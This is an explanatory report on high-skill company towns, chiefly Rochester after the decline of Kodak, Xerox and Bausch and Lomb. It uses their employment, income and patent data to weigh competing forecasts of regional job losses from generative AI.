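# High-skill company towns and what their decline suggests about regional job losses from AI

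## What is a high-skill company town, and why compare AI's effects with its decline?

A high-skill company town is a city where one or a few employers of educated workers account for a large share of the jobs, income or research. Rochester, in western New York, is the best-studied case. Kodak (photographic film), Xerox (copiers) and Bausch and Lomb (eye care) led its economy for much of the twentieth century. All three later shrank, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Elsewhere in the state, General Electric held a similar place in Albany, and IBM in Binghamton.

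Economists who study local job loss have mostly focused on factory towns. That made sense for earlier technology, since robots and office software most affected routine work in smaller, less educated places. Generative AI, which produces text, code and analysis on request, applies most to well-paid office work, and so to the metro areas with the most of it. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* describes this reversal. Job losses from AI have barely begun to show in the statistics. Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, reported unemployment of 3.8% in the US tech sector, where most AI-related layoffs had taken place, compared with 4.3% in the whole economy.

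There is little direct evidence of how AI affects regional employment, so people argue from precedent, usually an industrial one. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* calls the fall in US manufacturing, from 19.6 million jobs in 1979 to 11.5 million in 2009, the closest available template. *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio* (Jick and Usher, 2026) uses a steel city as its precedent. But steelworkers and software developers differ in schooling, pay and how readily they move for work. A city that lost its main employer of chemists and engineers may be a closer precedent, and there are enough such cities to study.

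### Which places count

In its older sense, a company town is a settlement where the main employer also owns most of the houses and shops. Many were coal camps. IZA World of Labor's *One-company towns* explains that such places are now rare and survive mainly in remote mining districts and the former planned economies. According to the article, they are fragile because there is little other business nearby, the company often pays for local services, and workers build up skills that no other firm wants. Many workers also lack the money or the information to move.

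*Employment Concentration and Resource Allocation*, a study of Russia by Commander, Nikoloski and Plekhanov, defines a one-company town as one where a single firm provides a significant share of total employment. The firm need not own the housing. A high-skill company town also depends on one firm, but its workers are highly skilled. A chemist who has spent twenty years on film emulsions may have skills as firm-specific as a miner's, but probably has more savings and a degree that employers elsewhere recognise.

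WKAR's radio discussion *Company Towns, After The Company Leaves Town* (2011) compared the two kinds of town. Newton, Iowa, lost 4,000 jobs, equal to a fifth of its population, when the appliance maker Maytag left. In Huntsville, Alabama, nearly half of all jobs relied on space and defence spending, and NASA, the US space agency, faced cuts. Both towns depended heavily on one source of money, but many of the people at risk in Huntsville did highly skilled work designing rockets.

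The most exact definition is based on patents. In *Not Invented Here*, Agrawal, Cockburn and Rosell (2009) studied the 72 North American metro areas with the most inventive activity between 1985 and 1995. For each area, they squared each firm's share of local patents, added up the squares and subtracted the total from one, with a small correction for sample size. The result ranges from near zero, when one firm holds nearly all the patents, to near one, when many firms share them. They computed a similar index across fields of technology, multiplied the two, and classed the 12 metro areas where the product fell below 0.6 as company towns.

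Rochester had the most patents of the twelve, about 10,950, and Kodak held 48.4% of them. The square of Kodak's share is 0.23, so Rochester's firm index cannot be higher than about 0.77. General Electric held 71.8% of Albany's patents, which puts that city's index below 0.5. The average for the sixty other metro areas was 0.94. The cut-off is a judgement, and Agrawal and his co-authors note that the twelve stand out by eye on a scatter plot. A patent count also gives no information about who works on the shop floor. Peoria, for example, qualifies because of Caterpillar, which makes earth-moving machinery, though few people would think of Peoria first as a city of scientists.

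The same study compares these places with technology hubs such as Silicon Valley, which are clusters of many firms and workers in the same field. Firms in a cluster are more productive because they are near each other (the agglomeration effect), partly because ideas and staff move between them. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so citations roughly track how ideas spread. In the company towns, 2.3% of citations went to patents by other local firms, compared with 5.2% elsewhere. Inventors in company towns cited their own firm far more often. Their work was no worse, since later inventors cited it about as often as comparable patents from other places. The weakness of company towns is that an engineer who loses a job there may have no other sizeable firm nearby to apply to, as there would be in Silicon Valley.

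Having many graduates does not make a city a high-skill company town. Ann Arbor and Madison have many degree holders, but a large university anchors each city, and it does not depend on one product that a competitor can make obsolete.

### How well the label fits Rochester

Rochester was only partly a high-skill company town. Kodak and Xerox supplied manufacturing, research and management jobs, as Steins (2003) noted at the time of the layoffs in *A Company Town's Bid To Reinvent Itself*. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) puts Kodak's workforce at around 62,000 in 1982, when the company accounted for half of the area's economic activity. Many of those workers mixed chemicals, coated film and packed boxes. Manufacturing once employed 60% of Rochester's workforce, according to the public radio station KCUR (2014).

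That last figure counts people by industry, so it includes Kodak's research chemists and accountants as manufacturing workers. It therefore overstates the number of production workers, and we can't tell from it by how much. So no average for Rochester, whether of wages or unemployment, shows what happened to its engineers. Evidence about them has to come from sources that track professionals separately.

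### The China shock, and what exposure means

Most of the modern vocabulary of local job loss comes from research on the China shock, the job losses that rising Chinese imports caused in US manufacturing areas from the 1990s to the late 2000s. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson did the founding work. Economists had long assumed that people who lost a factory job would move, or would find other work as wages adjusted. In many towns in the Midwest and the South neither happened, and many of the jobless stopped looking for work. The shock was also narrow. According to *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, 82% of American workers were in industries with no measured rise in Chinese competition, while about 5%, or 6 million people, were in industries where imports grew by at least 15 percentage points as a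 share of the industry's output.

Those 6 million were exposed. Exposure is the share of a worker's tasks, or of a place's jobs, that a shock could affect, not a forecast of job loss. Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer or the economy needs less of that work, regardless of the worker's conduct. The China shock destroyed an estimated 1 to 2 million jobs, some of them at suppliers or customers outside the heavily exposed industries. So even in a severe shock, most exposed workers kept their jobs or soon found others.

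The link between exposure and job loss is even less clear for AI, because nobody has yet measured how one leads to the other. A common measure of exposure, which EIG also uses, counts the tasks in an occupation that AI could help a person finish in half the time. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast might lose the job, keep it and do more negotiating, or find that cheaper contracts bring in more clients. Brookings also notes that exposure includes work that AI improves as well as work that it replaces.

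To score a place, researchers take each industry's or occupation's share of local jobs, multiply it by that industry's or occupation's exposure score, and add up the results:

exposure of a place = (share₁ × score₁) + (share₂ × score₂) + …

An imaginary town has two industries, a shoe factory with 20% of the jobs and a hospital with 80%. Chinese footwear imports rose by 77 percentage points of the industry's output, and hospitals faced no such competition, so the town's exposure to the China shock is 0.2 × 77 + 0.8 × 0, or 15.4 points. The calculation for AI is the same, but uses a score for each occupation's exposure to AI instead of import growth. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), a study by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, rates software developers at 89.5 out of 100 and fast-food and counter workers at 14.3. A town with 30% developers and 70% counter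 staff would score about 37, and one with the proportions swapped would score about 67. Real calculations cover hundreds of occupations. For Abilene, Texas, Digital Planet multiplied 50 chief executives by their score of 0.63, did the same for every other occupation, and divided the total of 31,890.5 by the 63,940 workers it could score, which gives 0.50. The Minneapolis Fed's *How local economic diversity improves worker welfare* describes research that weights national job growth rates in the same way, by each place's mix of work.

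The formula relies on predicted rather than observed use of the technology, and *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same caution about its own regional estimates. The formula also doesn't account for how many firms employ the workers. A company town like Rochester, with ten thousand engineers at one firm, would get the same score as a cluster with ten thousand engineers spread over two hundred firms.

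### Measuring what a loss does to a place

If a laboratory inside the city limits closes and most of its scientists live in the suburbs, figures for the city alone would miss much of the damage. Researchers therefore use the metro area, a city with its suburbs as the US statistical agencies draw it, or the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most residents both live and work. Commuting zones also include rural counties outside any metro area. They match the way people look for work, since more than 80% of job applications go to an employer in the applicant's own zone, according to PBS's *Why workers make less in company towns*.

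Losses also spread from one kind of worker to another. The local multiplier is the number of other local jobs that depend on one job in a firm that sells outside the region. If the multiplier is two, a camera maker that lays off 1,000 people puts 2,000 more jobs at risk in restaurants, building firms and dental practices. The multiplier is why Angelo's headline warning of an AI shock to the urban coffee shop makes sense. AI can do little of a barista's work, but it can do the work of customers whose spending pays the barista's wage.

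Finally, it is hard to know what would have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences estimates this by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same years. If unemployment rises from 5% to 9% in counties that lost a big employer and from 5% to 7% in similar counties that did not, the method attributes two of the four points to the loss. Calvert Jump (2025) used a refined version to test whether US counties with a state's flagship university do better in recessions. The flagship counties had much lower unemployment than comparable counties in the recession of 2008–09, no clear advantage in 2001, and higher unemployment in 2020, when campuses closed. This pattern suggests that steady spending by students and staff, rather than an educated population, is what usually protects university towns.

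The method assumes that the decline does not affect the comparison group. If Rochester's engineers move to Boston and look for work there, Boston is no longer a valid comparison, and skilled people move more than most.

### Two opposed expectations

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts and the public voice of the Digital Planet study, expects a "Wired Belt" to succeed the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes. He uses the term for knowledge-driven metro areas and university towns where AI displaces professionals. The study's central projection is that 9.3 million American jobs will be lost within two to five years, with a range from 2.7 to 19.5 million. This is a gross figure that excludes any jobs AI might create, and the range is wide because it is uncertain how fast employers will adopt the technology. Frey (2025), in *The 1970s gave us industrial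 decline. A.I. could bring something worse*, similarly argues that cities now risk underestimating AI, as manufacturing towns once underestimated the technology that led to their decline.

EIG draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that the China shock did lasting harm because it hit less educated workers in a few less educated places, whereas AI threatens the kinds of people and cities that came through such shocks well. Graduates move more readily and have transferable skills, and educated cities tend to grow and start new firms. Gioino (2026) reports in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* that Richard Florida, the urbanist who named the "creative class", also thinks AI will make cities matter more.

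Rochester might even gain from AI. The economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy expect displaced professionals to leave the expensive coastal cities for places with many graduates, cheaper housing and less exposure to AI. Morris's *Rochester and the looming disruption of artificial intelligence* lists the 23 metro areas that meet their conditions. Two of them, Rochester and Baton Rouge, are also among the twelve company towns in the patent study.

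Both camps are extrapolating. The pessimists expect professionals to fare as factory towns did, and the optimists rely largely on how educated people fared in shocks that mostly hit other workers. In high-skill company towns, large numbers of educated workers lost their own employer, so each side should be willing to say in advance what it expects to find there. Kodak's engineers lost their jobs while other employers around the country were still hiring engineers, which may not be true for workers displaced by AI. Bad outcomes for those engineers and their city would therefore be stronger evidence against the optimists than good outcomes would be against the pessimists.

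## What happened to Rochester when its big employers shrank?

Kodak's workforce in the Rochester area peaked in 1982 at a little over 60,000. Fewer than 7,000 of those jobs remained when the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Yet the metro area now has about 100,000 more jobs than it had in 1980, while the city itself is among the poorest in the United States, so Rochester can be read as either a hopeful precedent or a warning.

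### How many jobs went, and how fast

Official statistics do not count jobs by company, so the record comes from head counts in the local press. Two Rochester Business Journal articles, *Fifteen years that reshaped Rochester business* (2002) and *Kodak loses title as top employer* (2005), have figures for all three big firms. For Kodak alone, the Rochester Beacon's *An enduring legacy* gives the peak number of jobs, its *Kodak's long shadow* (2019) gives the number in 2007, and the public radio station WRVO's *Rochester after Kodak* gives the number at the bankruptcy. *Closure of the Kodak plant in Rochester, United States* (Atteridge and Strambo, 2021), a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, extends the count to 2016.

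| Date | Kodak | Xerox | Bausch and Lomb | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 60,400 | | | Rochester Beacon |
| 1987 | 44,000 | 12,853 | 3,500 | Rochester Business Journal |
| 2002 | 24,640 | 11,500 | 1,300 | Rochester Business Journal |
| End of 2004 | 16,300 | 8,325 | 1,500 | Rochester Business Journal |
| Start of 2007 | 12,500 | | | Rochester Beacon |
| January 2012 | under 7,000 | | | WRVO |
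| Late 2013 | 2,300 | | | Atteridge and Strambo |
| End of 2016 | 1,600 | | | Atteridge and Strambo |

By some counts, Kodak employed 62,000 people locally at its peak. It shed about 3,300 local jobs a year between 1982 and 1987, then about 1,300 a year until 2002. When the market for film collapsed in the early 2000s, the pace rose to nearly 3,000 a year. Xerox's local workforce fell by only 11% between 1987 and 2002, and then by more than a quarter in little over two years. Bausch and Lomb, always by far the smallest of the three, had cut nearly two-thirds of its local jobs by 2002.

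Kodak's decline from 62,000 jobs to under 7,000 eliminated about 55,000 jobs, equal to about 13% of the metro area's 414,400 jobs in 1980. *How Has Rochester Avoided Decay?* (Nettler, 2012) repeats that 1980 total from the New York Times. Spread over thirty years, the loss was under half a percentage point a year. Even during the burst of cuts in the mid-1980s, Kodak eliminated only about 0.8% of the area's jobs each year. An ordinary bad recession cuts jobs much faster while it lasts. Rochester lost 2.8% of its jobs between 2008 and 2009, according to FRED's *All Employees*, a table of official payroll counts published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

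The 13% overstates the number of people Kodak put out of work. In August 2004 the company sold its Remote Sensing Systems business to ITT Industries, and nearly 2,000 employees moved to the new owner. Kodak's local employment fell by 4,300 that year, so the sale accounted for a little under half of the drop. Kodak also sold other whole divisions. But the 13% leaves out everyone whose job depended on spending by Kodak or its staff, and that number is much harder to estimate.

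Several widely repeated figures about the three firms do not fit these counts. Atteridge and Strambo repeat the claim that Kodak alone accounted for half of the area's economic activity in 1982, but Kodak had 15% of the jobs. Field Discovery's *Vertical Integration and Regional Economies* describes the 62,000 as roughly half of the city's working population, perhaps because somebody divided a metro-wide employee count by the number of workers in the city alone. Kent Gardner, the Rochester Beacon's opinion editor, is more careful. He counted 74,000 employees at Kodak, Xerox and Bausch and Lomb together in 1980, or 17% of the total, and their share approached half of the local economy only after he added suppliers and spillovers.

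Even the estimate that the three firms supported half of the economy looks high. If 17% of jobs supported half of the economy, each job at the firms supported almost two others. The firms shed about 48,000 jobs between 1980 and the end of 2004, so about 90,000 other jobs should have disappeared too. Instead, total employment rose. Either each job supported far fewer than two others, or other employers added enough jobs to offset very large losses.

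Atteridge and Strambo repeat another New York Times estimate, that the three firms once employed as much as 60% of Rochester's workforce. That would have been about 249,000 people. The 60% may be a mistake for 60,000, the number of people the three firms employed in 1987. The public radio station KCUR gives the same percentage for manufacturing as a whole, but that could only be true of a much earlier time or a much smaller area. According to FRED, factories employed 124,100 people in the metro area in 1990, or 25% of all jobs.

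Atteridge and Strambo write that Kodak had cut more than 80% of its workforce by the turn of the millennium. But it still had about 24,600 local employees then, so it had cut roughly 59%, and it did not reach 80% until about 2007. More than 20,000 of the losses came after 2000, so any account of how well Rochester coped has to look hardest at those years.

### Why Kodak fell

Atteridge and Strambo report that Kodak's decline is usually blamed on its decision to hold back the digital camera, which it invented in 1975, to protect its film business. The usual explanation also includes cheaper film from its Japanese rival Fujifilm and bad investments outside photography.

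Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, describe Kodak's decades of expensive attempts to find a second business. Kodak began competing with Xerox in photocopiers in 1975 and bought the drug maker Sterling in 1988. It also developed digital products, and the Rochester Beacon's *What went wrong at Kodak?* puts its spending on digital photography at $2 billion. Its 1975 digital camera prototype was as big as a toaster and took twenty seconds to record an image, and a sellable camera had to wait for cheaper processors and memory. By 2005 Kodak was the top-selling digital camera brand.

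Kodak's digital cameras did not make enough money. Film had been so profitable partly because it was hard to make, and a newcomer would have had to absorb years of losses before matching Kodak's costs. Digital cameras had far fewer barriers to entry, so many capable firms came in, and then phones replaced cameras.

Kodak also made plain mistakes. It challenged Polaroid in instant photography, and a court awarded Polaroid $909 million for patent infringement. Its 1982 disc camera took poor pictures while Japanese firms sold 35-millimetre cameras (both recounted in the Los Angeles Times, 1991). The company's failure was avoidable. Fujifilm went through the same collapse in demand for film and more than doubled its sales between 2000 and 2010, while Kodak's fell by nearly half.

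A better-run Kodak may not have saved Rochester's jobs. In reply to the Rochester Beacon's article, a reader who had worked at Kodak for more than forty years wrote that film needed tens of thousands of skilled people to run very complex plants, and that nobody needed those people once the plants closed. A successful Kodak might have made its money elsewhere, with fewer staff. Stronger foreign competition is a more likely cause of the first round of cuts than digital cameras. Kodak lost more than a quarter of its local workforce between 1982 and 1987, years before consumers could buy a digital camera.

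### Two accounts of what followed

Atteridge and Strambo found that people tell two stories about Rochester after Kodak's decline. In the optimistic one, the city reinvented itself. Metro employment rose from 414,400 in 1980 to 503,200 in 2010, and the population of the wider area grew from 970,000 to about 1.1 million. Former Kodak staff founded or joined companies where they used the optical and chemical skills they had learned working with film. Joel Seligman, then president of the University of Rochester, said the economy had become much more diversified and knowledge-based, in a New York Times article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

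Other figures support a more pessimistic view of Rochester. Wages there were above the state and national averages in the 1980s but below both by 2010. Shops and offices in the centre stood empty. Almost a third of residents lived in poverty in the mid-2010s, and Rochester was the fourth-poorest city in the country in 2015, according to census data. The city school district's high-school graduation rate was 46%.

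Atteridge and Strambo write that Rochester had 110,000 poor people, almost a third of whom had jobs, but this figure presumably describes all of Monroe County, which contains the city and its nearer suburbs. It comes from a report on wages in the county, and it would be more than half of the city's roughly 210,000 residents.

The two stories can mostly both be true, because the job totals are for the metro area and the poverty rate is for the city. A family that moves from the city to a suburb lowers the city's population but not the metro area's. Rochester had been losing families this way for decades before Kodak shrank. The city had about 332,000 residents in 1950, 242,000 in 1980 and 211,000 in 2020, so three-quarters of the loss came before 1980, while Kodak was still growing towards its peak. Monroe County grew by 250,000 people between 1950 and 2012, WRVO reported. The end of film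 was therefore not the main cause of the city's population loss, though the loss of factory jobs surely made things worse for those who had stayed.

Job counts also give every job the same weight. If a coating engineer on $90,000 retires and a hospital hires an orderly on $35,000, employment does not change, but the area's payroll falls by $55,000. Kodak paid well above the local average, and Gardner estimates that in the early 1980s its annual bonus alone equaled 2% of the metro area's payroll. Car dealers and builders presumably lost business when that bonus shrank, but job counts do not measure the lost income.

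The evidence on skill, the remaining difference, is thinner. Atteridge and Strambo conclude from newspaper and magazine reports that the new openings went mainly to skilled workers, and that unemployment stayed high among the less skilled. This is plausible, since a photonics start-up is more likely to hire a former Kodak engineer than a former Kodak packer, but they did not track any group of laid-off workers to see where people ended up. Their evidence on race and pay is firmer. In nearly every industry in the county, workers from minority groups earned less than white workers with the same level of education, and they were over-represented in the largest and lowest-paying service industries.

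### Rochester beside Buffalo, Syracuse and the nation

The optimistic account depends heavily on the rise from 414,400 jobs to 503,200. The official series in FRED begins in 1990 with 490,100 jobs, so about 76,000 of the 88,800 extra jobs, or 85%, had been added by then, while Kodak still employed tens of thousands of people locally. The true gain may be smaller, because the statistical agencies sometimes redraw metro areas and the 1980 figure may cover fewer counties. Employment reached 529,500 in 2000, fell to 499,100 in 2009, and was 514,900 in 2024. The latest monthly figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Economy at a Glance*, is 518,600 for September 2026, 0.5% lower than a year before and about 2% below the 2000 peak.

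Buffalo, a little over an hour's drive west, is a fair comparison because it has the same state taxes, similar winters and its own industrial past. Employment grew much faster in Rochester than in Buffalo in the 1990s, by 8% compared with 2%, according to FRED. But between 2000 and 2024 it fell by 2.8% in Rochester and 0.2% in Buffalo.

A crude difference-in-differences, subtracting Buffalo's fall from Rochester's, leaves 2.6 points, or about 14,000 jobs that Rochester would have kept had it done as well as Buffalo. Kodak cut its local workforce by about 23,000 over those years. If the cuts had also reduced other local employment and nothing had replaced the lost jobs, the gap should have been well over 23,000, so other employers must have made up part of the loss. Buffalo is an imperfect control. Its industrial base was shrinking too, so the calculation doesn't measure what Rochester lost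 compared with a healthy city. Some former Kodak employees may also have found work in Buffalo, which would make the gap look bigger than it should.

The comparison with Buffalo also weakens the optimists' common claim that Rochester's newly diverse economy protected it in the Great Recession. The recession was milder in Rochester than in the country as a whole. But Buffalo, which had not reinvented its economy in the same way, lost 2.5% of its jobs between 2008 and 2009, slightly less than Rochester, and returned to its 2008 level a year earlier.

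Syracuse, the next metro area to the east, has hardly grown either. It had 315,000 jobs in 1990 (the sum of FRED's service and goods-producing jobs) and 322,200 in October 2026 (also from FRED), a rise of about 2%. Rochester gained 5% from 1990 to 2024. The New York Fed's *Regional Rochester* (2026) compares the three areas on more recent measures.

| | Rochester | Buffalo | Syracuse | New York State | United States |
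|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in jobs, 2019 to 2024 | −2.0% | −1.8% | −1.3% | +0.8% | +4.7% |
| Change in population, 2014 to 2024 | −0.7% | +0.7% | −1.7% | −0.7% | +6.5% |
| Median household income, 2023 | $71,200 | $68,880 | $70,000 | $80,150 | $76,170 |
| Adults over 25 with a degree | 36.9% | 36.0% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 36.2% |

Rochester now looks like its two neighbours, and all three have fallen far behind the country. Brookings (2004) found that total personal income in Upstate New York rose 9% after inflation in the 1990s, compared with 29% nationwide, and that jobs and earnings had both grown much more slowly there than in the nation as a whole over the two decades from 1980. ACT Rochester, which tracks statistics for the region around the city, found that total jobs there barely changed between 2001 and 2021 (0.4%), while US jobs rose 22%. The metro area's population grew about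 9%, from about 970,000 in the early 1980s to 1,056,000 in 2025, while the US population grew by half.

These comparisons make it hard to argue that Rochester reinvented itself, or to blame Kodak for all of its troubles. Other cities across Upstate New York stagnated without losing an employer like Kodak, and Rochester would probably have grown slowly even with a healthy film industry.

The pay data weaken the optimists' case more than the job data do. In 1990 average wages in Rochester were high for Upstate New York, and most of the region's larger metro areas compared fairly well with the nation, according to a talk published by the Empire Center, an Albany think tank. By 2023 Rochester's median household income was about 7% below the national median and 11% below the state's. Household income differs from wages because it includes pensions and depends on how many people in a home work,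 but together the figures suggest a relative decline. Rochester also no longer has a clear lead over Buffalo. Its median household income was about 3% higher in 2023, but its income per person was about 3% lower in 2014, according to official figures reposted by Open Data Network.

The lower pay goes much further in Rochester. In 2023, the median home there cost $200,000, or 2.8 times the median household income, compared with 4.3 times nationally. An engineer who kept a good salary after leaving Kodak could live very comfortably, which may help explain why many stayed.

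Output per resident is the one measure on which Rochester has done well. The Rochester Beacon's *Rochester Metro Monitor March 2019* (2019) reproduces Brookings rankings of large metro areas for 2007 to 2017. Rochester ranked 8th for growth in output per resident, Brookings's measure of standard of living, but 68th for growth in average wages and 74th for growth in jobs. Even the output figure is shaky, because estimates of local growth differ. Brookings estimates that the local economy grew by 13.7% over the decade. An estimate in the Rochester Beacon puts growth at little more than 6% between 2007 and 2018, even after excluding the industry that contained most of Kodak, whose output fell by 74%.

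The unemployment rate has made Rochester's economy look stronger than it is for a different reason, which is that it leaves out people who retire, move away or stop looking for work. It fell from about 9% in 2010 to 4.6% in 2017, close to the national rate, and was 4.2% in August 2026. The Rochester Beacon's *The 'triple whammy' that's hindering a full recovery* (2024) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave three reasons why Rochester and its neighbours recovered so slowly from the pandemic: a shrinking labour force, slow growth beforehand and a deeper fall in 2020.

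In the Rochester Beacon, Gardner tried to count every local job with a direct connection to Kodak and reached about 8,500, including roughly 1,350 at Kodak itself. The largest group, 4,600 people, worked for businesses that Kodak had sold, such as the medical imaging company Carestream. Nearly 1,000 worked for companies that Kodak had spun off, and slightly more than 700 worked for firms founded by former Kodak staff.

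Gardner acknowledges that his list is incomplete, and he asked readers to send in names he had missed. But even if the founders' companies employed ten times as many people as he found, they would have replaced only about 13% of the 55,000 jobs. Richard Deitz, an economist at the New York Fed, made a similar point to WXXI News (2017) about optics, photonics and imaging, where jobs pay very well but were too few to offset the losses in manufacturing, business services and retail. These job counts don't measure any wider good the founders' firms did through the ideas and staff they passed on to other companies.

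### What softened the fall

The slow pace of the decline probably helped Rochester most. Someone aged 35 in 1982 turned 65 in 2012, so Kodak could in principle have made a large part of its cuts by not replacing people who retired. Nettler considers the slow pace a blessing because it gave people time to look around and take their skills in medical technology or optics to small firms before they had to.

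Shrinking by not hiring was worse for the next generation. Children in Rochester had grown used to following their parents into Kodak, and they were the first to lose that chance. When the Rochester Business Journal surveyed local executives in 2002, one of their main worries was that young adults were leaving for better jobs. Layoff counts leave out the people who would have worked at Kodak but never got the chance. They may be the largest group that its decline displaced, in a loose sense of the word.

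Severance and pensions also helped, though the evidence for how much is mostly anecdotal. The importer who wrote to the Rochester Beacon was an electronics engineer who had used a generous buy-out to start his company, and he later hired several other former Kodak employees. Another Beacon reader recalled that the manager who had turned around Kodak's black-and-white film business in the early 1990s left with the last of the big retirement packages. Pensions don't depend on the local job market, so a retired chemist who stays in Rochester keeps paying the barber and the roofer. Employers can only provide this kind of support if they are still solvent when they cut jobs, as Kodak was for most of the thirty years.

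The University of Rochester and its hospitals added the most jobs to offset the losses. By the end of 2004 the university had 16,565 employees to Kodak's 16,300, counting part-time staff, and had become the area's largest private employer. By 2012 it had about 20,000. Most of the growth was in medicine, and Kodak's founder, George Eastman, had paid for much of the university's medical and dental schools.

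In the wider metro area, education and health services grew from 68,400 jobs in 1990 to 133,500 in 2025, according to FRED. Manufacturing fell from 124,100 jobs in 1990 to 50,400 in 2024. Education and health now provide about a quarter of all jobs, as manufacturing did in 1990. Atteridge and Strambo cite a speech that put the growth in education and health jobs between 2000 and 2015 at more than 40%. That figure is often quoted but too high, as the official series shows a 29% rise.

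Rochester lost 70,000 factory jobs and gained 65,000 in schools, clinics and hospitals, which kept the total steady, but only some of the new jobs suited the people who had lost the old ones. Rochester employs physician assistants at 2.38 times the national rate and nurse practitioners at 1.84 times, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These are good professional jobs, but they require clinical degrees, so a 50-year-old emulsion chemist can't move into one any more easily than a machinist can. The growth probably helped the chemist's children or spouse more than the chemist.

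Kodak's decline didn't cause the growth in Rochester's health care jobs. Health care has expanded almost everywhere in the United States as the population has aged, and Rochester would have added nurses anyway. The region was lucky that an industry largely unaffected by the price of film grew as film disappeared. By 2026 that growth had paused. In September, education and health services had 135,100 jobs, 0.1% fewer than a year earlier. Over the same period, professional and business services, which includes many lawyers, engineers and consultants, lost 1.8% of its jobs.

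## How does the loss of one employer affect the skilled firms around it?

A big employer can support the firms around it in two ways. Its researchers exchange ideas with researchers at other local firms and move between firms, and its staff spend their wages in local shops, restaurants and clinics. Kodak's decline is a rare chance to test how much the research links matter, because the switch from film to digital cameras was worldwide and had little to do with Rochester's other firms. There was some reason to expect a small effect, because inventors in company towns seldom cited other local firms in the patent study by Agrawal and his co-authors. Kodak's neighbours should therefore have had few shared ideas to lose.

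### Inventors outside Kodak

The economist Enrico Moretti (2019), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found a large effect. He used about 4.2 million US patents that inventors applied for between 1971 and 2007 and later received. He located each patent by the inventor's home address, since companies often file from a distant headquarters, and sorted the addresses into 179 areas that together cover the country. He measured an inventor's output as the number of patents credited to them in a year, with co-inventors splitting the credit equally.

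Kodak employed 51% of Rochester's inventors in 1996 (49% in a later draft of the paper). The number it employed there fell 84%, from a peak of 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. The number of inventors in the area as a whole fell by 50.5%.

Moretti compared 1996, when Kodak's share price peaked, with 2007, the last year in his data. He dropped every Kodak inventor, in Rochester and elsewhere. He also dropped anyone with a patent in photography or electrophotography, the process copiers use, because the collapse of film could have hurt them directly. That left inventors at firms such as Corning (glass), Bausch and Lomb and General Motors. If their output fell more after 1996 than that of inventors in other cities, something other than film sales must have caused the larger drop.

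One of his two comparisons was cross-sectional, using everyone who filed a patent in 1996 and everyone who filed in 2007, whether or not they were the same people. In that comparison, output per inventor fell by 7% to 10% more in Rochester than in other cities, depending on the controls.

The second version follows 8,213 people who filed patents in both 1996 and 2007, and counts them as Rochester inventors if they lived there in 1996, even if they had left by 2007. The average logarithm of output fell by 0.412 among the Rochester inventors and by 0.206 among the rest. The difference of 0.206 means that the Rochester inventors' output fell by 19% relative to the others' (1 − e^(−0.206) = 0.186). A Rochester inventor with one patent a year in 1996 would have had about 0.66 a year by 2007, compared with 0.81 for an inventor elsewhere. With more controls, the difference grows to as much as 0.321,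 or 27%.

Moretti suggests that the two versions differ because other Rochester firms hired some of Kodak's best researchers, who raise the 2007 average in the cross-sectional version but are missing from the version that follows the same people. If so, the 7% to 10% is closer to the loss per inventor at Rochester's other firms, and the 19% is closer to the loss for inventors already working there. Inventors still in Rochester in 2007 had output 27% to 33% lower than comparable people elsewhere. Moretti gives this result less weight because people choose whether to stay, and those with better prospects may have left.

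### Does the size of the cluster explain the loss?

Moretti reads the Rochester result as evidence that inventors produce more when many others work nearby. He estimates an elasticity of 0.0662 using inventors in every city and year, meaning that a cluster 10% larger goes with about 0.66% more patents per inventor.

That elasticity is far too small to account for what happened in Rochester. Moretti reports that the cluster shrank by 49.2% relative to other cities, but this figure is a difference in logarithms of 0.492, which is an ordinary fall of 39%. The elasticity therefore predicts that output would fall by 0.0662 × 0.492 = 0.033, or about 3%. The output of the inventors he followed fell six times as much.

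Moretti does not reconcile the two numbers directly, but he gives reasons to think 0.0662 is too low. Inventors appear in his data only in years when they file a patent, so the data omit the years when they produced nothing. If people in small clusters have more of these empty years, the true effect is bigger. He also finds larger effects among the most prolific inventors, and anyone who filed in both 1996 and 2007 is likely to be fairly prolific. His elasticity estimates for Rochester alone are between 0.13 and 0.25, but those come from the cross-sectional version. Even these are below the elasticity of about 0.42 that would produce the 0.206.

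The missing years are too small a factor to explain the gap. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Investors*, the economist Michael Wiebe (2026) re-examined Moretti's data and code. When he filled in gaps of one or two years with zeros, in a version reported in his appendix, the elasticity rose from 0.047 to 0.067 on a slightly different measure of output. That is an increase of less than half, and explaining the fall in Rochester would take a sixfold increase. Wiebe also found that the elasticity is much higher in large clusters than in small ones, which a coding error had hidden in the original. But even his highest figure for any group of clusters, 0.219, predicts a fall of only about 10% in Rochester, which could just about fit with the cross-sectional estimates but not with the 19%.

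Wiebe's main criticism is that Moretti's evidence does not rule out other explanations for the association between big clusters and productive inventors. Rising stars could move to big clusters, or a local subsidy could attract inventors and also pay for their equipment. Moretti addressed this by checking whether inventors' output changed when they moved to a cluster of a different size, and by predicting each cluster's growth from the hiring its firms did in other cities, which local subsidies should not affect. According to Wiebe, the first check did not use the changes in cluster size that came from moving, and the second had a coding error that subtracted one city's figures from another's. After he corrected them, neither gave a statistically significant effect. He acknowledges that the first result might be weak because the data misrecord some moves. The *American Economic Review*, which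 had published Moretti's article, accepted the criticism for publication in 2026.

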